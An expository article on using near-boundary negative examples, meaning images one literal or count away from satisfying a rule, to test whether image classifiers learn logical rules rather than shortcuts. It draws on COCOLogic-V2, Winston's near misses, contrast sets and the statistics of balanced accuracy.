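# Near-Boundary Negative Examples as a Test of Rule Learning in Image Classifiers

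## Rules, image classifiers and negative examples

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label. In the simplest case the label is yes or no, and the correct one depends on a rule about what the picture contains, such as "a traffic light, and one of bicycle, bus or train". A photograph of a bus at a traffic light is a positive because it satisfies this rule, and a photograph of a kitchen is a negative because it doesn't. *COCOLogic-V2* (Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule as one of ten to test whether classifiers learn logical conditions from photographs. Here "one of" most likely means "at least one of", because the other rules use the word "exactly" where the number of kinds matters, and the paper's list of failing cases has none with a traffic light and two kinds of vehicle.

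A rule is built from concepts, which are properties that an image has or lacks, such as "contains a traffic light" or "contains a bus". A literal is a concept or its negation as it appears in a rule.

A classifier that accepts any busy street would do rather well on this rule. Traffic lights and most buses and bicycles are found in streets, so nearly every positive shows a busy street and the classifier accepts it. It also correctly rejects kitchens, beaches and giraffes. But it wrongly accepts a street with a passing bus and no traffic light, or one with a traffic light and plenty of cars but no bicycle, bus or train.

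Both of these streets are near-boundary negatives, which are images that fail the rule but would satisfy it if one literal or one object count changed. Adding a traffic light to the first street, or a bicycle to the second, would flip the correct label. The kitchen is a far negative because it would need more than one such change, in this case adding both a traffic light and a vehicle. For a rule that includes a count, such as "exactly three bowls", a table with four bowls is a near-boundary negative.

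Nearness here means distance from the rule, which may not match how alike two pictures look. A picture of a train crossing open country with no traffic light in view is one literal away from a positive, though it looks nothing like a street corner. The busy-street classifier would correctly reject it, but because the picture doesn't show a busy street rather than because it breaks the rule.

"Busy street" is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data but is not part of the rule.

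### Training, testing and balanced accuracy

A typical classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train it, engineers run it on pictures whose correct labels they know, measure how far its answers are from those labels, and use an algorithm to adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times over the whole set of pictures. No one specifies that traffic lights matter. Each picture is labeled only "yes" or "no", and any setting of the weights that reproduces those labels counts as a success. If few of the training pictures show a street with a bus and no traffic light, the rule "busy street" gives the correct label for nearly all the pictures.

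The engineers test the classifier on pictures they kept out of training and count the correct answers. This test detects a classifier that has only memorised its training pictures. It detects shortcuts much less reliably, because the held-back pictures usually come from the same source as the training pictures, and a shortcut that works on one set tends to work on the other.

Plain accuracy can also mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose a test set of 1,000 photographs has 100 positives and 900 negatives. A program that always answers no is right 90 per cent of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on positives and the accuracy on negatives. The same program gets 0 per cent on positives and 100 per cent on negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than random guessing.

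But suppose that 90 of the 900 negatives are busy streets that miss one condition of the rule. The busy-street classifier accepts all 100 positives and rejects the other 810 negatives. Its accuracy is 100 per cent on positives and 90 per cent on negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 95 per cent. It is wrong on all 90 streets where its shortcut and the rule give different answers.

### Two other kinds of model, and a collection of photographs

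It is hard to tell what an ordinary classifier responds to by examining its internal workings. Researchers designed concept bottleneck models to make this easier. The first stage of such a model predicts named concepts from the picture, such as whether it contains a traffic light or a bus. The second stage computes the label from those predictions alone. Someone who finds a mistake can then read the predictions and see whether the model missed an object or had the objects right and combined them wrongly.

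Steinmann and colleagues say the main attraction of such models in high-stakes fields like healthcare and finance is that people can check them manually in this way, but they add that researchers have often assessed them only on tasks with a single label per image. A model with a readable list of concepts can also still learn a shortcut. For example, the second stage could predict "busy street" by giving small weights to cars, trucks and pedestrians, all of which are sensible concepts.

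A vision-language model, such as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7, takes images and text and answers in text. A user can state a rule in words and ask whether a photograph satisfies it, without training the model on that rule. The user can also show the model positive and negative examples and ask what the rule is. A model may be able to state the correct rule without being able to apply it correctly to a new photograph, or the reverse.

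Testing these systems on real photographs requires pictures with known contents. A standard source is COCO (Common Objects in Context), a 2014 collection of everyday scenes in which human annotators marked the objects and named their categories. The categories include traffic lights, bicycles, buses and trains. From the annotations, a short script can work out the label for any rule about which objects are present and how many, without anyone looking at the photographs again. However, annotation errors can make these labels wrong. If an annotator overlooked a small traffic light, for example, the script can label a positive example as negative.

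### Winston's near miss

Interest in negatives that almost qualify predates all of these systems by several decades. Winston's MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), describes a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from scenes of toy blocks. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015), in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, credit Winston with the idea of the near miss, a negative example that is very similar to a positive one. The two should differ in few respects, ideally only one, so that when a teacher says the second example does not belong, the learner can tell which difference is responsible.

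Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, present the arch lesson in four scenes. Winston's program first turned each scene into a network of objects and relations. It could recognise some relations from the start, such as one block supporting another or two blocks touching.

1. The first scene shows two upright blocks with a third lying across them. The teacher says that this is an arch, and the program stores the network under that name.
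2. In the second scene the uprights stand in contact, with no gap between them. The program finds that the stored arch is the closest match and identifies the scene as an arch. The teacher says that it is not one. The difference between the two networks is the contact, so the program marks contact between the uprights as forbidden.
3. The third scene lacks the support relations: the uprights no longer hold up the top block. Again the teacher says that this is not an arch, and the program marks support as required.
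4. In the fourth scene the top block is a wedge where it had been a brick, and the teacher says that this is an arch. The program searches its memory for the smallest class that contains both bricks and wedges, finds "prism", and loosens its description accordingly.

The program's final description amounts to a prism-shaped body resting on two upright blocks that do not touch. Each of the two near misses added one necessary condition. A far negative, such as a single ball on the floor, would have added almost nothing, because it differs from an arch in so many respects that the program could not have identified which ones mattered.

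The method depended heavily on the teacher. McLure and colleagues point out that the teacher had to know the program's internal representations and label the near misses. They add that Winston tested the program only on block scenes. Minsky and Papert concede that examples in the wrong order could mislead the program irreparably. They also note that the program needed a ranking of differences, with support and contact ahead of colour, for instance.

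The program also kept only one description per concept, so it could not learn a concept with an "or" in it, such as the traffic light rule, which a picture can satisfy in three ways. Minsky and Papert's account of the fourth scene suggests that, after seeing a traffic light with a bus and a traffic light with a train, such a program would look for the smallest class that covers both vehicles. If that class were "vehicle", the program would then wrongly accept a traffic light with a car.

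A further difficulty is that a near-boundary negative among ordinary photographs does not isolate the missing condition for a learner. Winston's second scene of blocks differed from his first in one relation, and the program's networks showed which. Two photographs of a bus, one with a traffic light and one without, may be only one literal apart under the rule, but they will also differ in the weather, the buildings, the camera angle and the number of people on the pavement, so they are far apart by most other measures. The negative still works as a test, because the correct answer is no regardless of these other differences.

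### Bongard's problems

Winston's learner had a teacher who chose each example carefully. In 1967, the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard had set a harder version of the task in the appendix to a book on pattern recognition, which contained one hundred visual puzzles. OEBP, an online encyclopedia of such puzzles, describes them as a general intelligence challenge for machines. Each puzzle has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver has to find a simple description that fits every picture on the left and none on the right. The answer is that description, such as "large versus small", rather than a label for a thirteenth picture.

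The two sides are sometimes plain opposites, such as large figures and small ones (Linhares, 2000). Problem 44, whose solution appears in Quanta Magazine (2017), is less obvious. All twelve drawings show a line with a kink and two loops. On the left the kink lies between the two loops, and on the right both loops lie on the same side of the kink. Listing the parts doesn't help, because the list is the same for every drawing and only the arrangement separates the two sides. In Winston's terms, the six drawings on the right are near misses for the rule on the left. They rule out the answer "has a kink and two loops", which six unrelated pictures, such as triangles, would not have ruled out.

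Even so, twelve pictures can never exclude every rule but one, because some odd or long-winded description will always fit as well. The solver has to guess the simple rule that the designer probably had in mind. Quanta Magazine compares this with science, where a researcher can make up new examples and find out by experiment which group they belong to. The solver of a Bongard problem cannot do this unless the designer is available to answer.

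Much like the solver, an ordinary classifier in training gets a fixed set of pictures and can't get labels for others. If the negatives are mostly kitchens and beaches, "busy street" separates the positives from the negatives about as well as the rule does, and it may even be simpler. The person testing the classifier, however, knows the rule and can pick pictures that would be classified differently under the rule and its likely alternatives. Many near-boundary negatives meet this condition.

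### When a classifier has learned the rule

Minsky and Papert give the example of a child who has learned 7 + 5 = 12, 39 + 54 = 93, and a hundred other sums. They would not agree that this child had learned to add. For that, the child needs a procedure that also works on numbers it has never tried.

One could tell whether Winston's program had learned the condition about contact by looking for it in the program's stored description. Minsky and Papert contrasted this with learning schemes that end in an array of numbers, none of which has a meaning of its own. Present-day classifiers are far more capable than the simple systems Minsky and Papert were writing about, but training them also produces an array of numbers. For most of them, the practical evidence of whether they have learned a rule is how they classify well-chosen pictures.

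Correct answers on positives and far negatives are not enough to show that a classifier has learned the rule, because the busy-street classifier gets those right too. Correct answers on streets that lack only the traffic light would be evidence against the "busy street" explanation, though the classifier might still be using some other shortcut. Wrong answers on those streets could mean that the classifier never learned that the traffic light matters, or that it learned this but mistook a street lamp for a traffic light.

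## How a near-boundary negative is defined and built

Steinmann and colleagues derive the near-boundary negatives of COCOLogic-V2 from the rules alone, before they pick any photographs. They first rewrite each rule in disjunctive normal form, a list of alternatives joined by "or", each made up of literals joined by "and". Any yes-or-no rule over a fixed list of concepts can be written this way. Each alternative is a positive variant, meaning one distinct way a picture can satisfy the rule. They then flip one literal at a time in each variant, so that "a cup" becomes "no cup" or the reverse. Where the rule counts objects, they change a count. Every result that breaks the rule becomes a near-boundary type, and a negative photograph that matches none of these types is a far negative.

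### Exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza

The rule named Double Serving accepts a picture that shows exactly two of three things: bottles, cups and pizzas. It doesn't matter how many there are of each. In disjunctive normal form the rule is:

(bottle and cup and no pizza) or (bottle and pizza and no cup) or (cup and pizza and no bottle)

The three variants have three literals each, which gives nine flips. For example, one variant has a bottle and a cup but no pizza. Removing the bottle leaves only a cup, removing the cup leaves only a bottle, and adding a pizza gives all three. All nine flips break the rule because each changes the number of kinds from two to either one or three. But several flips produce the same combination, as this list of all eight combinations shows.

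| Bottle | Cup | Pizza | Status | Flips that produce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | positive | none |
| yes | no | yes | positive | none |
| no | yes | yes | positive | none |
| yes | yes | yes | near-boundary | 3 |
| yes | no | no | near-boundary | 2 |
| no | yes | no | near-boundary | 2 |
| no | no | yes | near-boundary | 2 |
| no | no | no | far | none |

The nine flips therefore give only four distinct types. The one far combination, a picture with none of the three, would need two additions to become a positive. It is only one of the eight rows, but it probably covers most COCO photographs, including nearly all those of beaches and giraffes.

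### Overlapping variants and object counts

No flip in Double Serving turns one positive into another. Under the traffic light rule a flip can, because the rule's variants overlap. Flipping the bicycle in "traffic light and bicycle" gives "traffic light and no bicycle", which also describes a street with a traffic light and a bus, and that street is a positive. Steinmann and colleagues therefore list this type of negative as a traffic light with none of bicycle, bus or train. Their other three types are a bicycle, a bus or a train without a traffic light. These types also overlap, since a street with both a bicycle and a bus but no traffic light fits two of them.

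Four concepts have sixteen combinations. Under this rule, seven are positive, eight are near-boundary negatives and one is a far negative. Any correct disjunctive normal form of the rule gives the same eight near-boundary negatives, but their grouping into types depends on how compactly the rule is written. With the four types above, an average over types gives three quarters of its weight to pictures without the traffic light. If each of the seven positive combinations were a separate variant, there would be eight types, and pictures without the traffic light would get seven eighths of the weight.

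Counting rules need a convention for changing a literal. For the rule "exactly three bowls or exactly three cups", flipping the first literal would give "not exactly three bowls", which is true of almost every photograph. Steinmann and colleagues change the number instead, which gives four types: one or two cups, four or more cups, one or two bowls, and four or more bowls. Under this convention, a table with forty cups is near the boundary, while a table with no cups or bowls is far from it. The result must also be checked to be negative, since a table with two cups and three bowls fits "one or two cups" but satisfies the rule.

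They treat zero differently in other rules. Surf Trip requires equal numbers of people and surfboards, with at least one of each. One of its near-boundary types is a person with no surfboard, so a wedding photograph counts as a near-boundary negative. Single Mode Traffic requires exactly one kind of vehicle from bicycle, motorcycle, car and bus. Its list has six near-boundary types, one for each pair of vehicles, and seems to leave out pictures with none of the four, although flipping one literal produces them. Each of these decisions determines whether a large group of probably easy pictures counts as near or far.

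### A rule with no far negatives

"Either dog or car", another of the ten rules, accepts a picture that shows one of the two but not both. Its variants are "dog and no car" and "car and no dog". The four flips give two results, a picture with both and a picture with neither. No other kind of picture breaks the rule, so every negative is a near-boundary negative.

The kitchen was a far negative for the traffic light rule, but it is now one step from a positive because adding a dog would make it one. The beach and the giraffe are also one step away. None of the three looks much like a photograph of a dog or a car, so a classifier could reject them all without learning that the rule excludes images with both a dog and a car.

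A negative can also look much like a positive but be far from the boundary in logic. Herd Alone requires at least two cows, two elephants or two sheep, and no person. A photograph of a farmer with a single cow is a far negative, because making it positive takes two changes, adding a cow and removing the farmer. Yet it probably looks more like the positives than most COCO photographs do, so a test set built on nearness in logic can leave out some of the negatives that look most like positives.

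### Near false points in software

Software testers have long used the same construction to test conditions in programs. Ammann and Offutt's *Disjunctive Normal Form Criteria* defines a near false point as a set of truth values that makes a condition false but would make it true if one particular literal changed. York University's *Variable Negation Strategy* (2010) has testers negate each literal in turn and keep the result only if the output is 0, the same check the traffic light rule needed.

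Software testers use near false points to catch specific programming mistakes. For example, if the correct condition is "a and b, or c" and the programmer leaves out b, the program checks only "a, or c". Ammann and Offutt call this a literal omission fault. A test where a is true and both b and c are false exposes it, because the correct condition is false but the program's condition is true. The number of tests also stays manageable. For "a and b, or c and d", they need six of the sixteen possible combinations: two where a single alternative holds, and four near false points.

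A classifier that accepts every bus, with or without a traffic light, has in effect a literal omission fault. More generally, a near-boundary negative made by flipping a literal is a counterexample to the version of the rule that omits that literal. This helps to explain why the kitchen is such a weak test of "either dog or car". The faulty version it exposes would accept every picture except those with both a dog and a car, and a classifier trained on a thousand kitchens labeled "no" is unlikely to have learned that version.

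Two assumptions behind the software method don't hold for photographs. A program that checks a condition gives the same answer whenever the truth values are the same, so one test per combination is enough. A classifier works from pixels and may reject one bus without a traffic light but accept another, so each type needs many photographs. The testers also assume that the faulty condition is a small edit of the correct one, but a classifier may have learned "busy street", which is not an edit of the traffic light rule.

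### Contrast sets

The flipping construction makes no use of distances between pictures. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, start from a distance instead. They take an example x from a test set, which they call the pivot, and define the local decision boundary around it as

{(x′, y′) | d(x, x′) < ε}

A contrast set is any sample of inputs x′ whose distance from a pivot input x, according to some distance function d, is less than ε, each paired with its correct label y′. Its members usually have a different label from the pivot's. The boundary here is the rule boundary, where the correct label changes, not the model boundary, where a particular classifier's answer changes. A model counts as consistent on a contrast set only if it gets every member right.

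Gardner and colleagues work mainly on language, but one of their ten datasets pairs sentences with photographs. In one example, the sentence correctly says that two chow dogs, similar in colour and pose, are face to face. To make it false, they change "chow dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three", or they keep the sentence and swap in a different photograph. They want the changes to be small so that any accidental clue in the original remains. A model that relied on the clue will then wrongly judge the changed example to be true.

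The definition does not specify d or ε, and the contents of a contrast set depend heavily on both. For example, the pivot could be a photograph of a bottle and a cup, which is a positive for Double Serving, and d could be the number of the three literals on which two pictures differ.

- With ε at 1.5, the negatives in range are the bottle alone, the cup alone, and all three items together. The pizza alone is missing, because it differs from this pivot on all three literals, although it is one step from each of the other two positive variants.
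- With ε at 2.5, the range also takes in the other two positive variants and the picture with none of the three items, which is a far negative.
- With ε at 3.5, every photograph in the world is in range.

Now let d be the difference in pixels. Painting out a small bottle at the edge of the table changes few pixels, while adding a pizza that fills the foreground changes most of them, although each edit flips one literal. Slightly brightening the whole photograph changes every pixel but flips no literals. If ε is small, the collection might contain only retouched copies of the pivot, all with the same label, and therefore no negatives.

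Gardner and colleagues ask people who know the dataset well to write examples that are similar to the pivot but differ in a way that matters. The writers' judgement replaces both the distance function and the sampling method. Gardner and colleagues argue that crossing the boundary is hard to automate, since a program that could do it would usually have to be able to perform the task already. COCOLogic-V2 avoids this problem with COCO's annotations, but it can only use existing photographs, which usually differ in much besides the one literal. Editing a photograph would avoid these extra differences.

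### Kandinsky Patterns

*Kandinsky Patterns* (Müller and Holzinger, 2019) defines its difficult cases using a wrong guess at the rule. A Kandinsky Figure is a square image of simple geometric objects, each with a shape, colour, size and position. The objects never overlap, and a person can easily tell them apart. A Kandinsky Pattern is the set of all figures for which some statement is true. Because a computer draws the figures, there is no risk of an annotator missing an object.

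In Müller and Holzinger's main example, each figure has four objects. The true rule is that the objects form two separate pairs, each made of two objects of the same shape, and that the objects share a colour in one pair but not in the other. Two red squares with a blue circle and a yellow circle would satisfy it. Müller and Holzinger then consider two wrong hypotheses.

The first says only that there are two pairs of the same shape. This is too general, and it wrongly accepts two red squares with two blue circles. The second says that there are two triangles of different colours and two circles of the same colour. This is too specific, and it wrongly rejects the red squares with the blue and yellow circles. For any hypothesis, the counterfactual figures are those on which it disagrees with the true rule, in either direction:

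(K_h \ K_gt) ∪ (K_gt \ K_h)

where K_h is the set of figures that satisfy the hypothesis, K_gt is the set that satisfies the true rule, and the backslash means "except those in".

Some counterfactual figures are therefore positives. Near-boundary negatives can detect only classifiers that accept too much, while counterfactual figures can also detect those that accept too little. In a photographic test, separate scores for each positive variant reveal classifiers that accept too little, since one that has learned only the bus version of the traffic light rule will fail on the bicycles and trains.

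Müller and Holzinger supplied figures that they call "almost true" for two of their three public challenges. These figures fit a hypothesis similar to the true rule but break the rule itself. One of the two challenges shows nine circles in a grid. Shindo, Dhami and Kersting used this set in *Neuro-Symbolic Forward Reasoning* (2021) but left out the counterfactual figures "to simplify the problem". They give the rule for the positives as three red, three blue and three yellow objects.

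Even the simplified set was hard for ordinary networks. Shindo and colleagues trained a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, on 1,000 figures. It classified all of them correctly but scored only 50.76 per cent on new figures, half of which were positive. A second network, which received the output of an object detector, had the same two scores. Their own system reached 95.2 per cent, but they had given it the correct rule, so its score measures how well it can apply a rule, not whether it can learn one. Because the simplified set leaves out the counterfactual figures, a high score on it also can't rule out the simple hypothesis that those figures were meant to falsify.

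### Negatives that eliminate rival rules

A negative example is more informative the more candidate rules it eliminates, and in a simple setting we can count them. *What Makes a Gavagai?* (Ogata, Nishimura and Nakashima, 2026) treats a concept as a set of attributes and counts an image as positive if it has all of them. Given one positive image, the concept could be any non-empty subset of that image's attributes. A negative image eliminates every subset whose attributes are all present in it.

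Suppose the positive is a furry, striped cat, with one attribute each for shape, texture and pattern. This leaves seven candidate rules: three single attributes, three pairs and the full set. A furry, striped dog, labeled "no", eliminates "furry", "striped" and "furry and striped". A smooth, striped dog eliminates only "striped", and a smooth, spotted dog eliminates nothing. In general, a positive with n attributes leaves 2ⁿ − 1 candidates, and a negative that shares k of them eliminates 2ᵏ − 1 candidates. Negatives that differ in a single attribute eliminate the most, a point Winston had made with toy blocks.

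After the furry, striped dog, four candidate concepts remain, and all of them include the cat shape. If the true concept is just "cat-shaped", no further negative can show that the stripes are unnecessary. That requires a second positive, such as a spotted cat. Ogata and colleagues avoid this problem in their synthetic images by making every concept a single attribute, and they choose negatives that leave only one candidate.

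### Four senses of "near" compared

A negative can thus be near in at least four senses: one step from the rule boundary, similar to a positive in appearance, consistent with a rival rule, or close to the model boundary. Even for the simple traffic light rule, a negative can be near in one sense but not another. The table applies the four senses to five negatives, assuming that the rival rule is "busy street" and that the classifier has learned it.

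| Negative | Steps from a positive | Looks like a positive | Fits "busy street" | Close to this classifier's boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy street with a bus, no traffic light | one | yes | yes | no |
| Train in open country, no traffic light | one | no | no | no |
| Busy street with cars only, no traffic light | two | yes | yes | no |
| Quiet lane with a few cars, no traffic light | two | somewhat | barely | yes |
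| Kitchen | two | no | no | no |

Counting steps from the rule boundary gives a test for every condition in the rule. It doesn't require guessing what the classifier has learned, and the same test works for every classifier. However, the step count doesn't always match how hard a picture is, as the second and third rows show. The train picture is easy but counts as near, and the busy-street classifier gets the street with only cars wrong even though it counts as far.

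If two pictures differ only in the condition that decides the label, a classifier cannot tell them apart by the background. But similarity alone is a poor guide to the label, as Ogata and colleagues found when they tested three vision encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. They labeled a new picture positive if its embedding was more similar to that of the positive example than, on average, to those of the negative examples. Balanced accuracy was about 0.61 for all three encoders, where guessing would give 0.5. It was between 0.70 and 0.75 when shape defined the concept, and only about 0.54 when pattern did. A picture that is "near" according to such an encoder is therefore likely to have the right shape but may well have the wrong pattern. A classifier trained on the same embeddings might do better, since this method cannot learn which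 differences matter.

Negatives that fit a rival rule are the most direct test of that rule, but the tester has to think of the rule first. Among benchmarks in which a model must infer a rule from a few images, CURI draws negatives from rival rules, and Bongard-HOI uses negatives that show the same object as the positives.

Closeness to the model boundary depends on the classifier. The quiet lane is close because a few more cars and pedestrians would change the classifier's answer. The street with the bus is one step from the rule boundary but far from this classifier's boundary, and the classifier accepts it with confidence. Searching for hard cases by collecting the pictures on which the classifier is least confident would find quiet lanes but miss the confident mistakes. Collecting the classifier's mistakes, as some training methods do, would find the street with the bus, but the resulting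 set would be tailored to that classifier.

For the same reason, Gardner and colleagues advise against consulting a model while writing contrast sets, since the examples would then reflect that model's quirks. They also separate contrast sets from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to change the model's answer but not the correct one. Adversarial examples can show that a classifier is unstable, but not whether it responds when a condition of the rule changes, because no condition has changed.

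### What counts as one step

The number of flips between two pictures depends on the list of concepts. If the list had a single concept for "a traffic light with a bicycle, bus or train", every negative, even the picture of a kitchen, would be one flip from a positive.

That is an extreme case, but the problem remains when two lists can express the same facts. In Double Serving, we can replace the concept "cup" with "matched", which is true when a picture has both a bottle and a cup or has neither. This loses no information, because "bottle" and "matched" together determine whether there is a cup. A picture with none of the three items is now described as "no bottle, matched, no pizza". Flipping the first literal gives "bottle, matched, no pizza". This describes a picture with a bottle and a cup but no pizza, which is a positive. The only far negative has become a near one, though neither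 the rule nor the picture has changed.

Most people would say that "cup" is a natural concept and "matched" is an odd one, but the logic doesn't favor either. Philosophers face a similar problem when they try to measure how close a false theory comes to the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists translation invariance, the requirement that a measure give the same result in either vocabulary, among the serious problems for accounts based on likeness.

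The nine circles give a less artificial example. Recolouring one red circle blue in a positive that has three circles of each colour changes one object but two counts, since there is now one red circle fewer and one blue circle more. Because every figure has exactly nine circles, no colour count can change alone. If a step is a change to one count, this set has no near-boundary negatives.

In COCOLogic-V2, the categories that COCO's annotators marked determine the steps. These categories are everyday nouns, which makes the steps easy to understand but limits the conditions that a near-boundary negative can test. The categories can distinguish a picture with a dog and a couch from one with only a couch, but not a dog on a couch from a dog beside it. The flipping construction therefore can't produce that second kind of near miss, and Steinmann and colleagues leave relations between objects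 to future versions of the dataset.

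## What scores on near and far negatives can show

An ordinary test set is close to a random sample of pictures, so it contains few near-boundary negatives when the concepts in the rule are uncommon. Suppose a rule requires three concepts, each of which appears independently in 10 per cent of pictures.

| Concepts in the picture | Share of all pictures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| all three | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% | positive |
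| exactly two | 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7% | near-boundary negative |
| exactly one | 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 24.3% | far negative |
| none | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% | far negative |

Far negatives make up 97.2 per cent of the pictures. A classifier that labels a picture positive whenever at least two of the three concepts are present would be right on every positive and every far negative. It would be wrong on every near-boundary negative, so its near-boundary accuracy would be zero. Its accuracy on all negatives would still be 97.2 / 99.9, or 97.3 per cent, and its balanced accuracy would be 98.6 per cent.

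Someone using this classifier to search 10,000 pictures for positives would get 280 results, of which only 10 are positives. Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal this because it measures the 270 mistakes as a share of the 9,990 negatives, not of the 280 accepted pictures.

The result depends heavily on how common the concepts are. If each appeared in half of all pictures, 43 per cent of negatives would be near-boundary, and the same classifier would have a balanced accuracy of only 79 per cent. Real concepts are also not independent. If the three objects always appeared together, there would be no near-boundary negatives, and no random sample could show whether a classifier had learned the full rule or a rule about just one of the objects.

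The way people collect data can leave further gaps. Gardner and colleagues give an example from SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs on which models judge, among other things, whether the second sentence follows from the first. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where it does, in either the training set or the test set, so a model can treat these words as evidence that it doesn't follow and lose little accuracy. They argue that collecting more data in the same way would not help, because the new data would have similar gaps.

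### The weight of near-boundary negatives in balanced accuracy

Let s be the near-boundary share of the negatives in a test set. Then:

accuracy on negatives = s × near accuracy + (1 − s) × far accuracy

balanced accuracy = ½ × [accuracy on positives + s × near accuracy + (1 − s) × far accuracy]

Near accuracy here is the share of all near-boundary negatives, regardless of type, that the classifier rejects. Raising it from 0 to 100 per cent adds s/2 to balanced accuracy. In the three-concept example, s is 2.7 per cent, so the gain is about 1.4 percentage points.

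The formula also gives the lowest near accuracy that is compatible with a given balanced accuracy. The worst case is a classifier that makes all its mistakes on near-boundary negatives, which gives:

near accuracy ≥ 1 − 2 × (1 − balanced accuracy) / s

When s is 2.7 per cent, a classifier can have a balanced accuracy of 98.6 per cent even if its near accuracy is zero. Balanced accuracy would have to be almost 99.9 per cent to guarantee a near accuracy of at least 90 per cent.

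Steinmann and colleagues raised s in COCOLogic-V2 by adding photographs of the near-boundary types, but COCO had too few of them for some rules. Herd Alone, the rule about cows, elephants and sheep without a person, has at most 76 near-boundary photographs in the test set, about 2 per cent of its negatives. A classifier could get all of them wrong and lose only about one point of balanced accuracy. This is a good reason to report near-boundary accuracy separately, as Steinmann and colleagues do.

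### Averages over types

Steinmann and colleagues calculate the accuracy for each near-boundary type and then average over the types. This prevents a common type from swamping a rare one, but the average can be hard to interpret, as "either dog or car" illustrates. In the test set, 158 photographs show only a dog, 516 only a car, 19 both, and 4,307 neither. (These add up to 5,000, although the paper puts the size of the test set at 3,500. The example needs only the proportions.)

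A classifier can have high balanced accuracy without learning this rule, even though every negative is a near-boundary negative and s is therefore 1. One that accepts any picture with a dog or a car, including those with both, is right on all 674 positives and 4,307 of the 4,326 negatives, so its balanced accuracy is 99.8 per cent. Its near-boundary accuracy, averaged over the two types of negative, is 50 per cent, because it is right on every picture with neither and wrong on every picture with both.

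Several quite different classifiers share that score of 50 per cent:

| Classifier accepts | Positives | Both | Neither | Near-boundary accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any picture with a dog or a car | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 99.8% |
| any picture with a car | 76.6% | 0% | 100% | 50% | 88.1% |
| every picture except those with both | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50.2% |
| half of all pictures, at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
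| no picture | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Only the fourth classifier is guessing. The first has learned almost the whole rule and is consistently wrong about the one case where "or" and "either or" differ. So when Steinmann and colleagues describe near-boundary scores as at or below random guessing, they are comparing the size of the scores, and the model's answers may not be random. The scores for the separate types would show whether the model is guessing or consistently wrong about particular cases.

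The average also depends on how many types test each condition. Three of the four types for the traffic light rule lack the traffic light, so a classifier that ignores the traffic light and accepts any of the three vehicles scores 25 per cent. A classifier that ignores the vehicles and accepts any traffic light scores 75 per cent. Each classifier misses one of the rule's two conditions and gets every positive right, so the 50-point difference comes entirely from the list of types.

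### Reading the score together with accuracy on positives

Near-boundary accuracy means little by itself, because a program that always outputs "no" gets 100 per cent, as the last row of the table shows. Less extreme cases are probably more common in practice. A classifier that starts rejecting more pictures of every kind will score higher on near-boundary negatives and lower on positives.

Random guessing has no fixed score on near-boundary negatives. A program that labels a random 10 per cent of pictures positive gets 90 per cent on these negatives but only 10 per cent on positives. For any random guesser, the two figures add up to 100 per cent. A simple correction is to average them, leaving out the far negatives. Every random guesser then gets 50 per cent, as does a program that labels every picture negative.

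The classifier that accepts any two of three concepts also gets 50 per cent on this measure, down from a balanced accuracy of 98.6 per cent. It scores 50 per cent because it accepts both positives and near-boundary negatives, not because it is guessing. The dog-or-car classifier in the first row gets 75 per cent.

### Scoring a whole contrast set at once

Contrast consistency is a stricter measure than accuracy. It is the share of contrast sets that a model gets entirely right, including the original example. Take a set of four photographs for Double Serving, the rule that requires exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza: one with a bottle and a cup, one with only a bottle, one with only a cup, and one with all three. A classifier that accepts two or more kinds gets three of the four right, and so does a program that always answers no. On sets like this, both score 75 per cent on accuracy and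 zero on consistency.

Gardner and colleagues found large gaps between the two measures. On NLVR2, a dataset that pairs sentences with photographs, a model called LXMERT got 76.4 per cent on the original test and 61.1 per cent on the altered examples, but it was consistent on only 30.1 per cent of the 479 sets. Much of the fall from 61 to 30 per cent comes from requiring the model to get every example in a set right, so it does not show a further weakness in the model. A typical set had the original and two altered examples, and if the model's mistakes were independent, it would get all three right about 0.764 × 0.611 × 0.611, or 29 per cent, of the time. Random guessing would get one set in eight right. Consistency scores are therefore only comparable between tests whose sets are about the same size.

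A low score might also mean that the altered examples are harder for everyone. To check this, Gardner and colleagues themselves answered at least 100 original questions and their altered versions on each of four text datasets, and nobody answered questions they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 6.8 points on the altered versions. The models' scores fell by 4.6 to 15.2 points on the same datasets.

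### How little three photographs show

Some near-boundary types, including two of the four for Surf Trip, are so rare in COCO that the test set has only three photographs of each. A classifier that gets all three right scores 100 per cent on that type, but this is very weak evidence of how it would do on other photographs of the same type.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the Clopper-Pearson confidence interval, which contains every true accuracy that a statistical test would not reject given the observed result. At the usual 95 per cent level, three correct out of three gives an interval from 29 to 100 per cent. A classifier with a true accuracy of 29 per cent would classify all three examples correctly about 2.5 per cent of the time, because 0.29 × 0.29 × 0.29 is roughly 0.025.

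The Clopper-Pearson interval is often wider than necessary. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no scores on small tests, which here runs from 44 to 100 per cent. The Wald interval, the simplest textbook formula, runs from 100 to 100 per cent, which leaves no room for uncertainty even though the test used only three photographs. In simulations, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found that the Wald interval contains the true value less often than it should, especially with small samples and high accuracies.

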